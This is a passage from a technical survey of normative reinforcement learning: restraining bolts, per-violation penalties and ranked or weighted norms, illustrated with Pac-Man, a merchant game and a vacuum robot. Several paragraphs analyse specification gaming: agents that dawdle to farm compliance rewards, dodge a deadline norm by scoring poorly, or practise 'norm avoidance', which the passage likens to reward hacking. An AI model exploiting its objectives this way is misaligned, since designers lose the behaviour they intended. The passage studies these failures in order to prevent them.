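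To test a contrary-to-duty obligation, Schiehl built a maze with two ghosts, two power pellets and no food. Pac-Man had to be benevolent, but if it was not, it had to eat the orange ghost. Pac-Man was going to lose either way, but could earn 200 points by eating a ghost first. An agent with a table of Q-values stood still in every test game and gave up the points. When Schiehl allowed it to move only east or west, both of which led to eating a ghost, it always went east and ate the orange one. The agent treated eating the orange ghost as the lesser violation, not as an acceptable alternative to benevolence.

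### Replacing the theorem prover with a table

Training this way is slow because the supervisor has to check every step. In Schiehl's small maze, training and testing a neural-network agent took about 40 minutes without norms and nearly eight hours with them. In the large maze, the norms increased the time from about two hours to more than 24 hours.

Most of this work is repeated, because the prover's output depends only on the labels of the state and the action, and the agent encounters the same combinations many times. Neufeld therefore proposed a normative filter, a table computed once before training. For every combination of labels and every action, the table stores how many norms the action breaks. The agent can then look up this number and use it for run-time filtering, the penalty of −1 or violation counting.

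Neufeld measured the savings with the pacifist merchant:

| Training games | With the supervisor | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 732.62 ms | 3.34 ms |
| 1,000 | 1,508.54 ms | 6.87 ms |
| 2,000 | 3,028.99 ms | 14.14 ms |
| 3,000 | 4,541.65 ms | 20.85 ms |

The filter reduced training time by 99.54% on average. Building it took 484 milliseconds, so on these figures the time it saves makes up for the build time after about 330 games.

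The merchant needs only four combinations under the pacifist norms, because the program can ignore labels that no norm mentions and these norms mention only "at_danger" and "attacked". Norms about positions need many more. If the small Pac-Man maze had one label for each of the 15 cells Pac-Man could be in, another 15 for the ghost, and one for whether the ghost is scared, there would be over two billion combinations. Only 450 of these describe a single Pac-Man and a single ghost. Neufeld notes that a program could leave out the impossible combinations, but the published algorithm does not.

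The filter reduces the computation needed for training but does not make the trained agent easier to understand. The agent's Q-values reflect how likely violations are, but not which norms they involve. Neufeld suggests switching the supervisor back on to write a report on any step where the agent takes an action with a violation count above zero.

The supervisor still cannot handle norms about time, such as deadlines. For these, Neufeld and colleagues used penalties triggered by automata, which track what has already happened.

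## Normative restraining bolts and penalties for violations

A supervisor that checks one step at a time cannot enforce a deadline. Suppose a courier who damages a parcel has until the end of the shift to report it. When the shift ends, the current facts no longer show the damage, so the supervisor cannot determine whether the courier owes a report.

Ordinary rewards have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that should be rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. To reward this, the designer has to add the relevant part of the history to the state.

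### Running an automaton beside the environment

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) showed how to do this for requirements in temporal logic. The name comes from Star Wars, where owners fit restraining bolts to droids to limit what the droids do. Here a restraining bolt is a list of formulas, each with its own reward, which the agent receives whenever the formula is true of the history so far. Because that history is always finite, the formulas are written in a version of linear temporal logic for finite histories, in which "always" means "at every step up to the last".

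A program translates each formula into an automaton and runs it alongside the environment. An automaton that tracks the courier's duty to report needs three states:

| State | What changes it |
|---|---|
| Clear | Damage moves it to "owed", unless the driver reports in the same step |
| Owed | A report moves it back to "clear"; the end of the shift moves it to "violated" |
| Violated | Nothing |

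The program then adds the automaton's state to the agent's state. "At the depot, clear" and "at the depot, owed" become different states with separate Q-values, whereas without the automaton's state the agent would have a single estimate for both. Suppose filing a report loses the agent 2 points, missing the deadline deducts 50, and the shift ends in five steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for missing the deadline currently counts as about 29.5 points. A driver who owes a report should therefore file it, while a driver who owes nothing would lose 2 points and gain nothing by filing.

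The extended process is an ordinary Markov decision process, so the agent can use Q-learning or a similar method. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that the best policy for the extended process is also best for the original problem, where rewards depend on history.

They also showed that the agent need not observe everything the formulas mention. In one test, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It cannot recognize people or remember whom it has served, so on its own it learns only the shortest way to bring an item to somebody. The restraining bolt requires it to serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. The bolt has separate information about the guests' identity and age, but the robot receives only the automaton's state and the rewards. After about a minute of simulation, the robot had learned to serve both guests correctly. It could do this without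 recognizing them because they sat in fixed places. If they had swapped seats, the automaton's state would not have shown the robot where the minor was.

De Giacomo and colleagues chose a training time for each problem that was long enough for the agent to find a policy that met the requirements. Their tests therefore show that agents can learn such requirements, but not how reliably they do. Unlike a shield, a restraining bolt does not guarantee compliance during or after training, because a designer can set requirements that are impossible to meet.

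### Missing memory and missing duties

Contrary-to-duty norms cause two difficulties for learning agents, and an automaton solves only one of them. The automaton provides the record of damage that the courier needs to meet its duty to report the damage by the end of the shift.

The merchant's duty to unload its goods when attacked requires no such record, because the labels of the current state already show whether the merchant is in a dangerous cell and under attack. The duty has no effect on a planner with a single formula because the ban on dangerous cells makes it logically redundant, as Neufeld and colleagues proved in 2022. An automaton for the combined formula doesn't help, because it permanently enters a failed state as soon as the merchant is in danger.

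Separate formulas with separate rewards avoid this logical problem, but the courier would still need a record of the damage. A general method for contrary-to-duty norms therefore needs both memory and separate formulas. De Giacomo and colleagues' restraining bolt has both, but it rewards the agent for satisfying a formula, which turned out to be a mistake for norms.

### Why rewarding compliance fails

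When Neufeld and colleagues used compliance specifications in a restraining bolt in 2024, their agent got stuck in cycles instead of finishing its task. The bolt rewards compliance, and a conditional norm counts as obeyed whenever its condition is false. Under "always (at_tree → ¬extract)", which forbids cutting trees, the merchant agent earns the reward at every step it spends away from trees, so it can collect more by making the game last longer.

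They illustrate this with a small map that has one dangerous area, one tree and one rock. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each resource it delivers to the market. It also receives a reward r for every compliant step. Starting under attack in the dangerous area, it has three main options:

- **Comply:** it fights its way out, extracts ore after two steps, leaves the tree alone, and delivers the ore after ten steps.
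- **Cut the tree:** it does the same, but also extracts wood after four steps and delivers both resources.
- **Dawdle:** it stays in danger and keeps trying to escape, which always fails. After 15 attempts the damage reaches its limit and the merchant loses 50 points.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are as follows.

| Policy | Points from the game | Rewards for compliance |
|---|---|---|
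| Comply | 75.4 | 6.51 × r |
| Cut the tree | 143.0 | 5.86 × r |
| Dawdle | −10.3 | 7.94 × r |

The compliant merchant's 75.4 points are 50 × 0.9² for extracting the ore plus 100 × 0.9¹⁰ for delivering it. Because later rewards count for less, its ten compliant steps are worth 6.51r rather than 10r.

Complying is better than cutting the tree only if r is above 103.14, and better than dawdling only if r is below 59.99, so no value of r makes it the best of the three policies. Cutting the tree is best if r is below about 73.6, and dawdling is best above that. A different discount factor might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the merchant's main task.

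The calculation assumes that a merchant who cuts the tree loses the reward only for that step. An ordinary automaton for an "always" formula never recovers from a violation, so the merchant would lose the reward for the rest of the journey. Complying would then be better than cutting the tree for any r above about 22, so a reward of 40 would produce the right behaviour. But on a map with more trees, a merchant that had cut one would lose no further reward by cutting the others. De Giacomo and colleagues' version can also give a reward only at the end of an episode. This removes the incentive to delay, but again leaves every violation after the first unpenalised.

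### A penalty for each violation

Neufeld and colleagues therefore inverted the method. For each norm, a normative restraining bolt contains a violation specification, a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks the norm, and a penalty that the agent then receives. This follows Anderson's idea of defining an obligation by the violation that results from ignoring it.

In the example, let p be the penalty for cutting the tree. Complying is now worth 75.4 points, cutting the tree is worth 143.0 − 0.656 × p, and dawdling is worth −10.3. The merchant complies whenever p is above 103.14, and p no longer has an upper limit because the merchant earns nothing by waiting.

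A designer can obtain a violation specification by negating the compliance specification. "Always (q → p)" is false if q is true and p is false at some step, so the violation specification for O(p|q) is "eventually (q ∧ ¬p)". The same approach works for norms with deadlines. Neufeld and colleagues distinguish three types of obligation:

- **Punctual:** p must be true at every step at which q is true.
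- **Maintenance:** once q is true, p must stay true until a deadline.
- **Achievement:** once q is true, p must become true at least once before a deadline.

A courier firm might have one rule of each type:

| Type | Rule | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | Wear a seat belt whenever the van is moving | eventually (moving ∧ ¬belt) |
| Maintenance | After loading a frozen parcel, keep the freezer on until delivery | eventually (loaded ∧ (¬delivered until ¬freezer_on)) |
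| Achievement | After damaging a parcel, report it before the shift ends | eventually (damage ∧ (¬report until shift_end)) |

In the last formula, the part in the inner brackets is true if the shift ends and no report comes before that. If the shift never ended, the driver could put off the report forever without violating the norm.

### Repeated violations and exceptions

Once an "eventually" formula becomes true, it stays true, so its automaton never leaves the violated state. The agent would receive the penalty at every later step whatever it did, so it would have no reason to avoid a second violation.

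Neufeld and colleagues solve this by resetting the automaton after each violation. It returns to its initial state for punctual and achievement obligations, but for maintenance obligations it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the duty is still in force. If the freezer is off for three steps before delivery, the driver receives three penalties. Returning to the initial state would erase the record that the van is carrying a frozen parcel, so the driver would receive only the first penalty.

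The reset also cancels an achievement obligation that the agent has failed to meet. A driver who misses the deadline for reporting damage receives one penalty and then no longer has to report it. If the firm still wants a late report, it has to add another contrary-to-duty norm with its own formula and penalty.

An exception is encoded as a reward that cancels the penalty for a violation. Suppose opening a parcel carries a penalty of 100 points, but drivers may open one when a customs officer asks. The designer adds the formula "eventually (open ∧ customs_request)" with a reward of 100 points. When a driver opens a parcel at an officer's request, the penalty formula and the exception formula become true at the same step, and the two amounts cancel out.

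In defeasible deontic logic, an exception lifts the ban. With a normative restraining bolt, the agent still receives the penalty, so the refund has to match it exactly. When several exceptions to the same ban apply at once, their refunds can add up to more than the penalty. For example, if the firm also lets drivers open a parcel at the recipient's request, and refunds 100 points for that too, a driver who has both requests gains 100 points by opening the parcel.

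### Three norm bases for the merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on the Travelling Merchant, with 5,000 training games for each norm base. Their automata take both the merchant's action and the labels of its state as input, so a norm can refer directly to extracting or unloading. The 2022 translation into temporal logic did not allow this.

| Norm base | Formula | Points |
|---|---|---|
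| Pacifist | eventually at_danger | −5 |
| Pacifist | eventually (at_danger ∧ attacked ∧ ¬unload) | −120 |
| Environmentally friendly | eventually (at_tree ∧ extract) | −100 |
| Environmentally friendly | eventually (at_tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood) | +100 |
| Early | eventually (at_home ∧ (¬at_market until sundown)) | −50 |

The trained merchant behaved as intended under all three:

- **Pacifist:** it unloaded its goods in the dangerous area it had to cross, then avoided the other one.
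- **Environmentally friendly:** it extracted wood exactly once, because the permission applies only while it carries none.
- **Early:** it took a shorter and less profitable route and reached the market before sunset.

The pacifist merchant fought under norm-guided reinforcement learning, which gave it the same penalty of −1 for fighting and for unloading. Suppose again that ending the attack takes one step and leaving the cell takes another. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalties now total 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 points for unloading and 129.5 for fighting. The 9.5 points for being in danger apply in both cases, so the merchant only has to weigh the other 120 against the value of its goods. The second duty thus still matters after the merchant has broken the first, whereas a single formula would already be false whichever action the merchant chose.

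Separate penalties also correct a weakness of the earlier method, under which the merchant would have fought if unloading had taken two steps and fighting one. In that case, the merchant would now lose 13.6 points by unloading, still far less than by fighting.

Neufeld and colleagues note that if the automata had not been reset, the merchant would have gone through the second dangerous area too, because it would have kept receiving the penalty whichever route it took.

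None of these tests includes a contrary-to-duty norm that requires memory of an earlier violation. The duty to unload depends only on the current step, because the label "has_wood" already records that the merchant has taken wood. The norm about sunset has a deadline, but it applies from the start of every journey, not after a violation. The theory covers norms like the courier's duty to report, but these tests don't show how easily an agent learns them.

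### Larger state spaces

Each automaton added to the process multiplies its number of states. If a courier has ten duties that are each either owed or not, the extended process can have 1,024 times as many states as the original. In the worst case, an automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of its formula, although the norms tested so far need only a few states each.

The merchant's Q-values fit in a table, but Pac-Man has too many states for one. Even the smaller maze used in 2026 has more than 10¹⁶ possible combinations of eaten and uneaten food pellets. Neufeld and colleagues therefore combined normative restraining bolts with two deep-learning methods. Deep Q-networks estimate the Q-values with a neural network, while proximal policy optimization adjusts the policy directly. The network's input is 83 features of the game and the current state of each automaton.

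One norm base banned eating ghosts, and another required Pac-Man to eat one before its score reached 100. A third combined these conflicting norms with a contrary-to-duty obligation to give up a turn after eating a ghost. For each norm base and method, the researchers trained 20 policies and tested each in 10,000 games. The table shows the average number of violations per game. The figures for giving up a turn come from the third norm base, and the other figures come from tests of a single norm.

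| Norm | Method | Trained without norms | Trained with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not eat ghosts | Deep Q-network | 3.71 | 0.009 |
| Do not eat ghosts | Policy optimization | 3.64 | 0.005 |
| Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 | Deep Q-network | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 | Policy optimization | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Give up a turn after eating a ghost | Deep Q-network | 3.43 | 0 |
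| Give up a turn after eating a ghost | Policy optimization | 3.39 | 0.003 |

Under the third norm base, Pac-Man ate about one ghost per game and then almost always gave up its turn. This is much stronger evidence than the merchant's single route that an agent can learn to fulfil a second duty after breaking the first. But the second duty takes effect immediately, so this test doesn't involve a long memory either.

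Norms with deadlines were harder to learn. When the network received images of the game instead of features, it learned the ban on eating ghosts. It learned the norm with the deadline less reliably, and it failed when the two norms conflicted. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between missing a chance to eat a ghost and receiving the penalty.

### Writing the formulas and choosing the penalties

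Unlike the normative supervisor, a restraining bolt cannot derive obligations from rules. The supervisor can derive that unloading counts as negotiating, but the bolt's designer has to write "unload" into the formula. If singing also counted as negotiating, the designer would have to change the formula to "eventually (at_danger ∧ attacked ∧ ¬unload ∧ ¬sing)". But training is faster with the bolt, because the program only looks up each automaton's next state in a table and doesn't run a theorem prover.

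An agent may also find ways to escape a norm without breaking it. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns rewards in ways its designer did not intend. For example, the environmentally friendly merchant is allowed to extract wood whenever it carries none. If it could drop its wood without losing points, it could cut down every tree on the map without a net penalty. The actual game discourages this by deducting points when the merchant unloads anywhere but at the market.

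The designer also has to choose the penalties. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had found the merchant's penalties by trial and error. Because the agent adds penalties to its other rewards, it can still gain by violating a norm if the violation earns more than the penalty takes away. A penalty of 120 points keeps the merchant from fighting only while its goods are worth less than that. If the market paid three times as much, the merchant might start fighting again, even though the norms had not changed. The designer would then have to find new penalties and retrain the merchant.

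## Weighing and ranking norms that conflict

Choosing penalties by trial and error becomes harder when norms conflict. Suppose the merchant must stay out of dangerous areas and reach the market before sunset, but every route to the market crosses a dangerous area. The merchant can meet the deadline only by breaking the ban. The superiority relation of defeasible deontic logic doesn't settle this directly, because the two duties are not logical opposites and conflict only because of the map.

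Staying at home is the best policy for complying with the ban, and setting out is the best for meeting the deadline. No policy is best for both, so there is no maximally compliant policy. Someone has to decide which norm matters more, by weighting or ranking the norms.

### Suspending a norm at a price

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) presents an early method that uses weights. The method is meant for cases where norms conflict, in which planners that maximize the probability of satisfying temporal formulas cannot distinguish between policies.

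In one approach, the agent chooses at each step both an ordinary action and which norms, if any, to suspend. The automaton of a suspended norm stays in its current state for that step, so one breach doesn't make the rest of the history count as a violation. Each suspension adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight, with later penalties discounted. The planner then looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty.

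They tested this on a simulated robot vacuum cleaner in a two-room home, where a person wanders between the rooms. The robot has four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

In the simplest scenario only the duty to clean applies. The robot can't fulfil it all the time, because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. It cleans for as long as it can and then suspends the duty while it recharges, because if the battery went flat it would have to suspend the duty forever.

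In another scenario, a puddle on the floor would damage the robot but evaporates in three steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97, and the penalty for vacuuming up the water is 200, so the robot waits. It does vacuum up broken glass, at a penalty of 200, because the person has a 12.5% chance of walking into the room at each step, and the penalty for leaving the glass for one step would be at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001.

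In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. The interruption has an expected cost of 3.96. Once warned, the person can walk past the glass safely, so the robot leaves it there forever, which costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot warns the person.

This result depends on the discount factor as much as on the weights. With a factor of 0.995, a permanently dirty room would carry a penalty of 200 and the total penalty would be about 204, so the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less at all.

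The paper doesn't discuss contrary-to-duty obligations, but its method should cope with them because each norm has its own automaton and its own cost, as in a normative restraining bolt. The main practical limits are that the planner needs all the transition probabilities and that its computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. Ten norms give 1,024 combinations of keeping and suspending for every ordinary action. The designer also has to come up with numbers such as 5 and 40,000.

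### One objective for each norm

A designer may find it easier to rank norms than to assign each one a number. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues introduced ordered normative restraining bolts, which calculate the penalties from a ranking of the norms.

One approach treats each norm as a separate objective with its own Q-values, where every violation counts as −1. The agent adds these to its task values, weighting each norm by its penalty. This gives the same behaviour as subtracting the penalties from the reward, but keeps each norm's Q-values separate.

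The separation lets us state when a maximally compliant policy exists. If every state has an action that is best in the long run for every norm, a policy that always takes such an action minimizes the expected discounted number of violations of every norm at once. The merchant's dilemma does not meet this condition, because at the front door only leaving is best for the deadline and only staying is best for the ban.

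When the test fails, the designer ranks the norms in a lexicographic order. The policies are narrowed to those that are best for the top norm, then to those among them that are best for the next norm, and so on down the list, with the agent's own task last. At least one policy always remains, because each round keeps the best of what is left.

### Finding the smallest sufficient penalties

The agent still learns from a single total, so the ranking has to be turned into penalties. The following example uses made-up numbers and ignores discounting. The deadline ranks above the ban on danger, and the merchant has three plans:

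| Plan | Points from the game | Steps in danger | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross one dangerous area | 60 | 2 | 0 |
| Cross both dangerous areas | 160 | 4 | 0 |

The ranking selects the plan that crosses one area, because it meets the deadline and involves less danger than the other plan that meets the deadline. Let d be the penalty for each step in danger and m the penalty for missing the deadline.

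1. Crossing one area must beat crossing both: 60 − 2d > 160 − 4d, so d must be above 50.
2. Crossing one area must beat staying at home: 60 − 2d > −m, so m must be above 2d − 60.

The smallest whole numbers that work are d = 51 and m = 43. The totals are then −42 for crossing one area, −43 for staying at home and −44 for crossing both.

The ban ranks below the deadline but has the larger penalty. Its penalty must be 51 points a step to outweigh the 100 extra points along the dangerous route, while the deadline's penalty only has to make up for what the merchant loses by setting out. If the designer ranked the ban first, the merchant should stay at home, and penalties of 41 for danger and 1 for the deadline would be enough. Moving the ban to the top of the ranking would lower the penalty it requires, so nobody can infer the ranking from the penalties.

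The smallest penalties also leave little room for error. If the plan to cross one area earned 58 points instead of 60, its total would be −44, so the merchant would stay at home and break the top-ranked norm.

A real game has far more than three plans. Neufeld and colleagues list the relevant ones with an existing algorithm called convex hull value iteration. Ordinary value iteration repeatedly updates one number for each state, the value of acting as well as possible from there. The extended version keeps a set of lists for each state, where each list has one value per objective, and discards any list that is not best under any choice of weights. The policies that remain form the convex hull. The program picks the highest-ranked one, then uses linear programming to find the penalties with the smallest sum that make this policy score higher than all the others by a small margin.

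In the worst case, the hull's size is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which is about a trillion for 4 actions and 20 states. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities, as ordinary value iteration does. The merchant can learn without a model of the game, but the designer needs one to calculate the penalties, and that calculation already finds the value of the policy the merchant is supposed to learn.

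### The merchant under ranked norms

Neufeld and colleagues first tested the merchant on the conflict described above. With only the ban in force, it circled near its home until the game timed out. With the deadline ranked above the ban, it crossed the first dangerous area, avoided the second, more profitable one, and reached the market before sunset. The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for each step in a dangerous area, so here too the lower-ranked norm had the larger penalty. Calculating these penalties for two norms on a small map took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

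They then returned to the pacifist merchant. The calculation gave 2.9 for the ban on danger, instead of the earlier 5, and 67.7 for failing to unload under attack, instead of 120. The merchant behaved as before. The order of these two norms doesn't matter, because obeying one never requires breaking the other.

In the third test, the norms changed during the journey. The merchant was forbidden to extract wood, with a penalty of 88.1, but from the fifteenth step onwards it was permitted to do so if it was carrying no wood. It left the first tree alone, took wood from the second after the permission took effect, and then obeyed the ban again. The merchant needed no retraining because it left the permission's values out of its total for the first 15 steps.

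The designer can switch a norm off in the same way, or switch it back on. This works only for norms whose Q-values the agent has already learned, so a new norm still requires training. The designer may also have to recalculate the penalties, though not the convex hull. The learned values also still describe the policy the agent followed under the old norms. If the designer lifts the ban on danger, the merchant's values for entering the second area are still based on it behaving afterwards as if the ban were in force. Its next action will be no worse than before by the new standard, but it may not find the best route until it has learned more.

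### Guarantees for ranked values

Neufeld and colleagues adapted their calculation from work on moral values. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) give an agent a ranked list of values such as safety and comfort. Each value has a reward function that is positive for praiseworthy actions and negative for blameworthy ones. They treat the agent's goal as another value, "achievement", which can rank anywhere except first. A designer could therefore rank reaching the destination above the passengers' comfort but below safety, whereas Neufeld and colleagues always rank the agent's goal last.

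They prove that in any finite environment some set of positive weights makes the agent respect the ranking. For a single norm and a task, the weight must exceed

extra points ÷ extra violations

for every rival policy that does worse on the norm. In the merchant example, crossing both areas brings 100 extra points for 2 extra steps in danger, which gives 50. A finite environment has finitely many policies that need checking, so this ratio has a maximum, and any larger weight will do.

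For longer lists, the proof merges the lower-ranked values into one objective and repeats the argument, but this skips a step. Without a deadline, the ranking would favour staying at home, and a danger penalty of 41 would be enough to achieve that. But with this penalty, crossing both areas totals −4 and crossing one totals −22, so the merchant crosses both however large a deadline penalty the designer then adds. The theorem is still true, because the designer can make the lower-ranked penalty large enough to settle the comparison between every pair of plans, not just comparisons with the best one.

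In the main example of *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) have a car drive through a small grid with pedestrians and bumpy patches. They rank safety above comfort and comfort above achievement. The convex hull contains 14 policies. The resulting weights are 0.55 for safety, 0.75 for comfort and 1 for achievement, so the most important value again has the smallest weight. A car trained only to reach its destination scores 10 points for that objective and loses 27.5 on safety and comfort together. The car trained with the weights scores 6 and loses nothing. They report that the car's behaviour changes with the order of the values.

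The running time rises steeply with the number of values. On artificial grids with one dimension per value and seven cells along each dimension, the 2023 calculation took 6 seconds for four values, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and almost five hours for seven. Computing the convex hull took nearly all of this time. If the designer only reorders the values, the program can reuse the hull and finish in a fraction of a second.

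Both groups prove essentially the same thing, that any policy that is optimal for the combined reward respects the ranking. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write the individual rewards by hand, which Neufeld and colleagues consider a source of error. A restraining bolt instead generates them from temporal formulas and can therefore include deadlines. Neither proof covers an agent that has not finished learning. AIhub's account of the merchant states that violations are minimal only "so long as an agent learns optimal behaviour".

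### The car that stays in the garage

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues objected to the strict ranking that Emery Neufeld had helped to develop a year earlier. A self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions always has some chance of a collision on the road, however well it drives, but none in the garage. Because a strict ranking compares policies on the top norm first, it favors staying in the garage, regardless of the lower norms or the passenger's destination.

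The same happens if the car ought to take an injured person to hospital and this duty ranks second. A risk of one in a million is enough to keep the car parked, because no gain on a lower norm can make up for any loss on a higher one. The merchant never ran into this problem because its game involves little chance. It either has to enter a dangerous area or can avoid it with certainty.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore weaken the ranking. They judge a trained policy by a single number:

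quality = average score ÷ maximum score + the sum over all norms of b^rank × compliance

Compliance is 1 if the agent never breaks the norm and 0 if it breaks it as often as possible. More important norms have higher ranks, and two norms may share a rank. The number b controls how strict the ranking is. When b = 1, all norms and the score count equally. When b is above a threshold that depends on the problem, the formula gives the same result as a strict ranking.

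Suppose one policy has 99% compliance with the top norm and 50% with the lower one, and another has 98% and 95%. A strict ranking favours the first. With b = 10 and equal scores, the norms contribute 100 × 0.99 + 10 × 0.50 = 104 for the first policy and 100 × 0.98 + 10 × 0.95 = 107.5 for the second, so the weighted sum favours the second. It would favour the first only if b were above 45.

The agent still learns from penalties for violations, without access to this formula. The researchers use the formula to decide which penalties produced the best agent. Calculating a convex hull would be infeasible in Pac-Man, so for each norm base they tried 100 sets of penalties between 50 and 5,000, using a search program that concentrates on regions where earlier attempts did well. They trained five agents with each set and tested each agent in 1,000 games, with b = 10.

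The search also takes computing time. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single processor core, so training 500 takes about 2,500 core-hours. As a check, the researchers ran the search on the Travelling Merchant. The search found different penalties from the exact calculation, which looks for the smallest ones, but the merchant learned the same behaviour with either set.

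### Conflicting norms in Pac-Man

These tests used the same 5 by 18 maze, deep-learning methods and number of games as the previous section. The duty to eat a ghost before the score reached 100 ranked above the ban on eating ghosts. Some tests also added the strong permission to eat the blue ghost. The table gives the averages.

| Norms | Method | Missed deadlines per game | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Score |
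|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Deep Q-network | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84.2% | 1,490 |
| None | Policy optimization | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85.2% | 1,498 |
| Deadline and ban | Deep Q-network | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18.1% | 44 |
| Deadline and ban | Policy optimization | 0.04 | 1.03 | 81.7% | 909 |
| Deadline and ban, blue ghost permitted | Deep Q-network | 0.17 | 0.21 | 89.4% | 1,223 |
| Deadline and ban, blue ghost permitted | Policy optimization | 0.05 | 0.40 | 86.4% | 1,194 |
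| Deadline, ban and giving up a turn | Deep Q-network | 0.12 | 0.86 | 77.4% | 856 |
| Deadline, ban and giving up a turn | Policy optimization | 0.03 | 1.10 | 90.0% | 1,030 |

In the first two rows, "forbidden" means any ghost. Agents without norms ate about 1.8 orange ghosts per game, which is the right baseline when eating the blue ghost is permitted.

Under the deadline and the full ban, the ideal Pac-Man eats exactly one ghost. Pac-Man trained with policy optimization came close, but missed the deadline in about 4% of games and ate more than one ghost in 5.6%.

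The deep Q-network failed at the same task. In about half of its games it ate no ghost but did not miss the deadline. This is possible only if the score never reached 100, either because a ghost caught Pac-Man early or because Pac-Man avoided scoring. The formula for the norm counts a violation only when the deadline arrives, so an agent that plays badly enough never faces the conflict. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the deep Q-network, because the researchers had searched for these penalties using policy optimization and then reused them for the deep Q-network.

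When Pac-Man may eat the blue ghost, the norms need not conflict, because it can meet the deadline by eating a permitted ghost. Neither method fully managed this. The researchers also tried a second set of penalties for this norm base. With these, the deep Q-network averaged 0.08 missed deadlines per game instead of 0.17 and ate 0.05 orange ghosts instead of 0.21, but scored about 40 points less. The second set is clearly better by the researchers' own formula, so a search that trains five agents per attempt does not reliably find the best penalties.

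Some agents restricted themselves more than the norms required. With the ban and the permission but no deadline, the policy-optimization agent ate 0.73 blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.82 for its counterpart without norms. The deep Q-network made full use of the permission and ate 1.90. The researchers think the policy-optimization agent had trouble using its input features to tell the ghosts apart. Agents that saw images had a similar difficulty, because scared ghosts turn a very pale orange or blue.

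Obeying the ban alone did little harm to the agents' play. The highest possible score without eating a ghost is 995. Agents using the two methods averaged 869 and 839, and they won more games than agents without norms.

For the norm base with the deadline and the permission, the researchers also recalculated, without new training, which penalties they would have chosen for other values of b. As b rose towards a strict ranking, compliance with the deadline improved only slightly, while Pac-Man ate considerably more orange ghosts. This supports their objection, but only for one norm base in one game, and they had no strictly ranked agent for comparison.

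### Strict ranking or trade-offs

Strict ranking is most attractive when the top norm protects something that no number of smaller benefits should outweigh. Under Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights, injuring a person is as bad as damaging the robot 200 times. If the robot had to choose between one injury and 201 instances of damage to itself, all happening now, it would let the person be injured. A larger weight only raises this threshold. A ranking has no threshold, and the designer doesn't have to defend a number. The order also stays the same if the market triples its prices, although somebody has to recalculate the penalties.

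The case for allowing trade-offs between norms rests on risk. People who drive accept a small chance of hurting someone in order to get to work, and few would say they fail to take collisions seriously. A strict ranking can't represent that attitude. Under a strict ranking, even a one-in-a-million difference in the risk of violating the top norm outweighs every lower norm, just as a certain violation would, so in a world full of small risks the top norm determines every decision.

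Trading off norms, however, requires knowing how many violations of one are as bad as one violation of another, and the formula with b obscures that number. With b = 10, the formula treats one missed deadline as being as bad as eating 40 ghosts, although the deadline seems to count only ten times as much as the ban. This is because compliance is measured against the largest possible number of violations, which is one for the deadline and four for the ban. The penalty is therefore 100 for missing the deadline and 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 for eating a ghost. If the maze had more power pellets, each ghost would count for even less, even with the same norms.

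Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, leave the trade-off between values to the people in charge. Their program finds every policy that no other policy beats on all values, and an organisation such as a fire department then picks the one it prefers. The decision-makers see what each policy would lead to before they choose, and they can pick a compromise that no set of penalties would produce. Suppose three policies break two norms 10 and 0 times, 0 and 10 times, and 6 and 6 times. The last may seem the fairest, but under any positive penalties per violation, one of the other two has a lower total penalty.

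A designer can also keep the ranking but make it less strict, as Schiehl's agent did by treating nearly equal norm values as tied. The car would then count any policy with a collision risk below a fixed limit as safe enough, and choose among these policies by the lower-ranked norms. This lets the car leave the garage, but profit still can't justify a dangerous journey. However, the limit is another number that somebody has to choose, and an agent with a reason to go faster will take as much risk as the limit allows.

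## Policy repair, verification and argumentation as alternatives

If a new norm is introduced after training, an agent with a restraining bolt needs more training before it can follow the norm. A normative supervisor can enforce the norm immediately but doesn't look ahead. Researchers in Vienna have tried to combine immediate enforcement with looking ahead by having a planner repair the trained policy while the agent is running. Other researchers check a policy against its obligations before deployment, or let several parties argue about whether a norm applies.

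### Violations as costs

The planner uses answer set programming, the rule-based method that Waldner and colleagues used for their robot arm. The solver looks for answer sets, which are sets of statements that satisfy all the rules and contain nothing the rules don't support. Some rules offer a choice, such as "report or don't report". Constraints then narrow the choices down:

- **A hard constraint** rules out every answer set in which a certain combination of statements is true.
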